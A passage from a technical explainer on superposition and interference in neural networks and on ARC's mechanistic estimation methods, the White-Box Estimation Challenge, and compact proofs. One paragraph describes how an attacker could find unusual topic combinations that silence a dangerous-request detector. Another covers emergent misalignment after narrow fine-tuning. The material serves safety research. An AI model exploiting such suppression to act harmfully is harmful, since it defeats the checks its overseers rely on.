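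Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise or lower the number of effective features. The number sometimes doubled in simple two-class tasks, and it fell by up to 60% in ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain effective features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on small images, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the last layers gained up to four times as many. They conclude that a network can add features that help it resist attacks if it has spare capacity, but otherwise has to drop some features.

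This contradicts the idea that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but not necessarily the idea that attacks exploit interference. The number of effective features depends on how activity is spread over the learned features, and its formula does not include the overlaps between their directions. So a network could gain features while their directions overlap in a way that gives an attacker less positive interference to combine. The two studies of ResNet-18 also used different images and different measures. Neither could change superposition directly in a real network and measure the effect on robustness.

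In the last stage of an ordinary ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis counted 126 active dictionary features on a normal image and 351 on an image altered by a strong adversarial attack. A weaker, single-step attack raised the number only to 128. A strong attack can therefore break the sparsity assumption as well as the assumption that inputs are independent of the overlaps.

### Can safety analysis leave interference out?

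Olah and colleagues suggest that whether interference weights can be neglected depends on the kind of safety being studied. Analysis of robustness has to include them, because they may be one of the causes of adversarial examples. Analysis of alignment, which examines whether a network has learned to pursue aims that its developers did not intend, may be able to leave them out. Training does not favour interference weights, so an unintended aim produced by training should depend mainly on the real weights.

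If this argument is right, researchers could study a network's aims from its weights without accounting for every accidental connection. Olah and colleagues think that analysing a whole network in this way may depend on being able to ignore interference weights. They consider it quite likely that ignoring them is at least roughly right for alignment, but they are not fully convinced and say the claim "warrants serious scrutiny".

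Interference that hardly affects the loss may still matter, because the loss is an average over the training data, while safety often depends on rare inputs. Suppose a unit that helps to trigger a dangerous action fires falsely once in 3.5 million inputs. This hardly changes the average loss, but a system that handles a billion inputs a day would have about 290 such firings. Many would be too weak to change the output, and other units might prevent the action, but we cannot tell from the average loss whether they do.

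Missed firings could be just as serious. Toy experiments by Olah and colleagues showed that training can leave large negative weights between features that never occur together. If a unit that detects dangerous requests had such a connection, an unusual combination of topics could keep it from firing. An attacker could look for that combination and use it to make an apparently aligned system act harmfully.

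Overlaps may also affect what a network learns to do. In emergent misalignment, further training on a narrow, harmless task makes a language model behave harmfully in other ways. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to superposition. In this account, training that strengthens one feature also strengthens harmful features with similar directions, and the more similar the direction, the larger the effect. For example, if training moves h by 1 along the intended feature's direction, a unit whose direction overlaps it by 0.3 receives an extra 0.3. If that unit previously received 0.3 and has a threshold of 0.5, it now fires.

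This is evidence that overlaps are relevant to alignment, but it does not settle the question about interference weights. Olah and colleagues' proposal concerns analysing a network after training. If further training has made a harmful feature stronger, an analysis of the new network's real weights might reveal it. Minegishi and colleagues cast doubt on using an analysis from before that further training to predict the network's behaviour afterwards.

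The argument for ignoring interference is strongest for behaviour that training has rewarded many times, since such behaviour is unlikely to depend on accidental connections. It is much weaker for the claim that a network will never take a particular action. Supporting that claim would require a limit on the interference for every input the network could receive, and the known construction with such a limit can need more dimensions than giving each feature its own dimension.

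## Estimating average behaviour without running the network

We can work out a frequency such as one false firing in 3.5 million inputs without knowing the activation pattern on any particular input. To do this, we treat interference as a random quantity and find how often it pushes a unit past its threshold. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. Mechanistic estimation instead calculates the averages from the weights, without running the network.

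### One unit over many inputs

Suppose 10,000 features have random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and each is active with value 1 on 0.4% of inputs, independently of the others. An input then has 40 active features on average. A unit's overlaps are fixed, and only the set of active features changes from input to input. As in the earlier estimate, the unit's interference has a mean close to zero and a standard deviation of about 0.2.

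Let θ = 0.35, and consider inputs without the unit's own feature. The pre-activation minus the threshold then has mean μ = −0.35 and standard deviation σ = 0.2. If it follows a normal curve, it is above zero on 4.0% of inputs. The average output of a ReLU unit is

μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z, and φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the curve's height at z. Φ(μ/σ) is also the share of inputs on which the unit fires. The first term would be the whole answer if the pre-activation had its average value on those inputs. The second term corrects for the fact that the unit fires only when interference is unusually high. In the example, the two terms are −0.014 and 0.017, so the average output is about 0.003. The formula dates back at least to a 1999 paper by Frey and Hinton, according to Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output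 of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*.

Feeding the unit only its average interference, which is zero, would wrongly give an output of zero. Sampling would give the right answer, but would need about 4,400 inputs to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the true value.

### From one layer to the next

A unit in the second layer adds up the outputs of first-layer units, so its average input can be calculated from their averages. The spread of its input also depends on which of them fire together. For example, a second-layer unit might fire only when two first-layer units are both active, each on 4% of inputs. The second-layer unit then fires on 0.16% of inputs if the two fire independently, and on 4% if they always fire together.

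Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) track such dependence with cumulants, which are numbers that summarize a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are the averages of the activations. Second-order cumulants are their variances and their covariances, which measure how much pairs of activations rise and fall together. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and three-way dependence. For a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so higher-order cumulants describe how far the activations depart from normal.

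The algorithm, cumulant propagation, starts with the cumulants of the inputs and updates them layer by layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix is easy, because the new cumulants are weighted sums of the old ones. The ReLU is harder, and for this step the algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, which replaces the activation function with a polynomial that fits best where the pre-activation usually falls. For a pre-activation z with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a threshold of 0, the best quadratic is

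ReLU(z) ≈ 0.20 + 0.50z + 0.20z²

At z = 1 this approximation gives 0.90 instead of 1, and at z = −1 it gives −0.10 instead of 0. It predicts poorly whether the unit fires on a given input, but it accounts for about 97% of the variance of the unit's output. The algorithm calculates new coefficients for each neuron from the mean and variance of its pre-activation.

The same expansion gives the covariance of two units' outputs. If their pre-activations are standard normal with correlation ρ, the covariance is

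0.25ρ + 0.08ρ² + smaller terms

In a random layer of width m, two different neurons typically have a correlation of about 1/√m, or 0.06 for m = 256. The squared term is then 2% of the first, and later terms hardly matter. But a neuron has a correlation of 1 with itself, so dropping the later terms misses about 3% of its variance however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

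### Tests on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks made only of layers of neurons, with random weights, no biases and normally distributed inputs. The networks had 4 to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. To get the true averages, they ran about 17 billion random inputs through each network. They compared cumulant propagation with sampling that used the same number of arithmetic operations. The table gives the results for networks with 256 neurons per layer.

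| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

These results are for the most efficient versions, which store the higher-order cumulants in compressed form. Without compression, the third-order cumulants of 256 neurons fill a table of 17 million entries, and the fourth-order cumulants fill one of 4.3 billion.

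Sampling 5,695 inputs typically gives an error of 1.3% of an output's standard deviation. Reducing the squared error by a factor of 10 to 100 would lower that to between 0.1% and 0.4%. The algorithms save arithmetic rather than time. According to a note in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the paper, they often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized them for hardware.

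For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a given small error about m times faster than sampling, where m is the network's width. If it tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/m^K. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the researchers expect it to extend to others, and the ReLU networks they tested followed the predicted curve. They also conjecture that the error grows with the number of layers L, at most in proportion to (L/m)^K, which would make depth the algorithm's main weakness.

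The test most relevant to false firings replaced the last ReLU with a unit that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the unit's average output is its probability of firing. An event that happens once in 570,000 inputs usually doesn't appear in 5,695 samples. Cumulant propagation estimated probabilities that low with a relative error under 30%, using about as much computation as running those samples. It also outperformed every other method tested until the probabilities were almost a hundred times lower.

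Since the estimates change smoothly with the weights, training can use them directly. A rare but disastrous event may never occur during ordinary training, in which case the network doesn't learn to avoid it. Training on the event's calculated probability could penalize it even if it never occurs in the data. So far the researchers have only taught a random network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16, which took slightly more computation than ordinary training.

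These results assume conditions that differ from those in a language model. The weights are random, so the network has no learned features and a neuron's input can't be divided into signal and interference. The inputs are dense and normally distributed, whereas sparse features are usually zero. The proven guarantee applies only to the average error over randomly drawn networks, so the estimate for any one network could be much worse.

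### The matching sampling principle

ARC's longer-term aim is an algorithm that does at least as well as sampling for every network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states this as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every network has an explanation of its structure that is at most a constant factor longer than the list of its weights. Given both, an estimator should be able to predict the network's average output about as accurately as sampling, in about the same time. If sampling uses 1/ε² inputs, its expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output, so the estimator's error must be no larger than this.

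An explanation could contain the answer, so the estimator would have nothing to work out. ARC prevents this by splitting each input into two parts. The estimator receives a randomly chosen value for one part, called the context, and must predict the average output over all values of the other part. The explanation's length is limited, so it cannot list the answers for every context.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC does not define formally. Roughly, it must deduce the average from the network's structure instead of assuming that the inputs it has tested are typical. Suppose an explanation of the network implies an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its estimate only for those 100 inputs, because the explanation gives no reason to expect an output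 of 1 on the others.

Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate its average output. ARC gives the example of an output that is 1 only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Random sampling would need around 10¹⁸ inputs to observe a 1 once. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately with about a million inputs and multiply the results.

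The explanation does not have to make sense to a person, because only an algorithm has to use it. ARC expects it to be as large as the network and possibly as hard to read. The principle could therefore hold even if nobody can simulate the network in their head.

One of ARC's early test problems is to estimate the probability that a random vector has a nonnegative inner product with every direction in a given set of random directions. If each direction belongs to a unit with θ = 0, this is the probability that all the units are active at once. For two units, it depends only on the angle between their directions. In the pentagon, neighbouring units would both be active for 30% of random directions of h, and units two steps apart for 10%, compared with 25% for units whose directions are at right angles. There is no such simple formula for many units, but ARC reports a mechanistic algorithm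 that is competitive with sampling when the directions are random.

The general principle remains a conjecture. ARC argues that if an average differs from a naive estimate by more than chance would explain, there must be a reason, and an explanation can state it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture is bold. It implies, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

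### What training changes

If the network's inputs are jointly normal, each first-layer neuron receives a weighted sum of them that is also normal, whatever the weights. The formula for one unit therefore gives the exact average output of every first-layer neuron. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) gives exact expressions for the mean and variance of the output of trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer. *Exact closed-form Gaussian moments of residual layers* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) extends exact calculations to several other activation functions, including GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many language models use. The next layer is harder because its inputs are no longer normal.

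In a wide random network, the departures from a normal distribution are small and mostly of low order, but training can make particular high-order ones large. A low-order estimate can then be badly wrong. In the earlier example, six features that always occur together make a unit fire falsely on 1% of inputs. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation as their interference (0.006 and 0.06) gives a chance of less than one in 10¹⁶ of passing the unit's threshold of 0.5.

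Tracking every higher-order cumulant would correct the estimate, but 10,000 features form about 10²¹ groups of six, so an algorithm would need a way to select the ones that matter. ARC suggests giving it "advice" that identifies the important cumulants, and updating the advice at each training step. In one version of the matching sampling principle, a second algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation as it goes, taking at most a constant factor longer than training. If the two took equally long, building the explanation would double the total computation, which ARC considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

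In 2025, ARC reported progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second set of weights. Even in this narrow case, ARC did not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work, and its alternative was incomplete.

Some trained networks may still be simple on average. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) reports that networks became more complex during training, but quadratic approximations still explained over 95% of the variance in their outputs at the end. This is encouraging for estimates of typical behaviour but weaker evidence about rare firings, whose effects could lie entirely within the unexplained variance.

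### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, opened a public competition to improve on these methods. Entrants write an algorithm that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of every neuron in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd ranks entries by squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget they use, with no extra credit for using less than half. ARC said in its announcement that its own methods "break down as the depth grows", but that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

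| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Budget, in forward passes | About 65,000 | About 65,000 |
| Prizes | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Sampling did better in Phase 1 than ARC had hoped. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organizers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. If the conjecture about depth is right, the important quantity is the number of layers divided by the width. This ratio was 1/8 in Phase 1 and is 1/64 in Phase 2, the same as in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100. AIcrowd nevertheless expects the 16 layers of the Phase 2 networks to be a challenge.

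Phase 2 accepts entries until 17 October 2026. When it opened, AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on unseen networks to decide the prizes. The Phase 1 outcome counts against existing mechanistic methods in deep networks, but it does not refute ARC's expectation, which was about the best possible algorithms.

Thresholds appear to cause much of the difficulty. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey that a participant compiled with help from a language model, collects measurements from the entrants who published their methods. One team found that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46 times at four layers to 1.3 times at 32. Another traced about 97.5% of a simpler method's error to roughly 66 of the 256 neurons, those whose average pre-activation was within two standard deviations of the threshold. A third found that such neurons tended to cross their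 thresholds together, and that this tendency grew in deeper layers. A method that treats each neuron separately cannot capture this.

That third team combined calculation with sampling. It first used a quick normal approximation to sort the neurons. It treated those whose average pre-activation was more than three standard deviations below the threshold as always off, and those more than three above it as always on. It then used sampling only for the rest. This gave the lowest squared error of any published entry, although the leading entrants had published nothing. The result suggests that even in a network 32 layers deep, the weights alone are enough to tell whether many of the neurons will usually be on or off.

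### Proofs instead of estimates

An estimate can be wrong without warning. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) instead uses explanations of a network to prove limits on its performance. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as turning an explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach on a given set of inputs. Running the network on every input would give the exact accuracy, but there are usually far too many inputs. A good explanation should allow a much shorter calculation while keeping the guaranteed accuracy close to the true one.

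Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers with one attention layer and no MLP, trained to find the largest number in a list. They found preliminary evidence that a better understanding of the network leads to shorter proofs. A more faithful explanation also gave a tighter guarantee, so the guarantee can serve as a test of the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* cites two later papers, from 2024 and 2025, that use the method.

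The main obstacle they identified was "compounding structureless errors", meaning many small errors without any pattern that could shorten the proof. Interference between random directions is an error of this kind. With 40 active features, it typically totals about 0.2, but a proof that uses only the sizes of the overlaps has to cover the case where all 40 have the same sign, which gives 1.26. With θ = 0.35, the proof's upper bound on the output of each absent feature's unit is therefore 0.91, although the average output is 0.003. The bound for the next layer has to cover the worst combination of these possible outputs, so the guarantee soon becomes too loose to be useful.

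A proof could avoid this by accounting for how the signs combine, but doing so for every set of active features would take far longer than running the network on a sample of inputs. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case limits with heuristic guarantees for the typical case, which is close to what ARC is attempting. This gives up certainty about the particular network. For the six features that always occur together, the normal estimate is too low by a factor of more than 10¹³, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake. A proof that only added up the sizes of the overlaps would correctly allow for the unit firing, but it would also fail to rule out firing in thousands of units that almost never fire.
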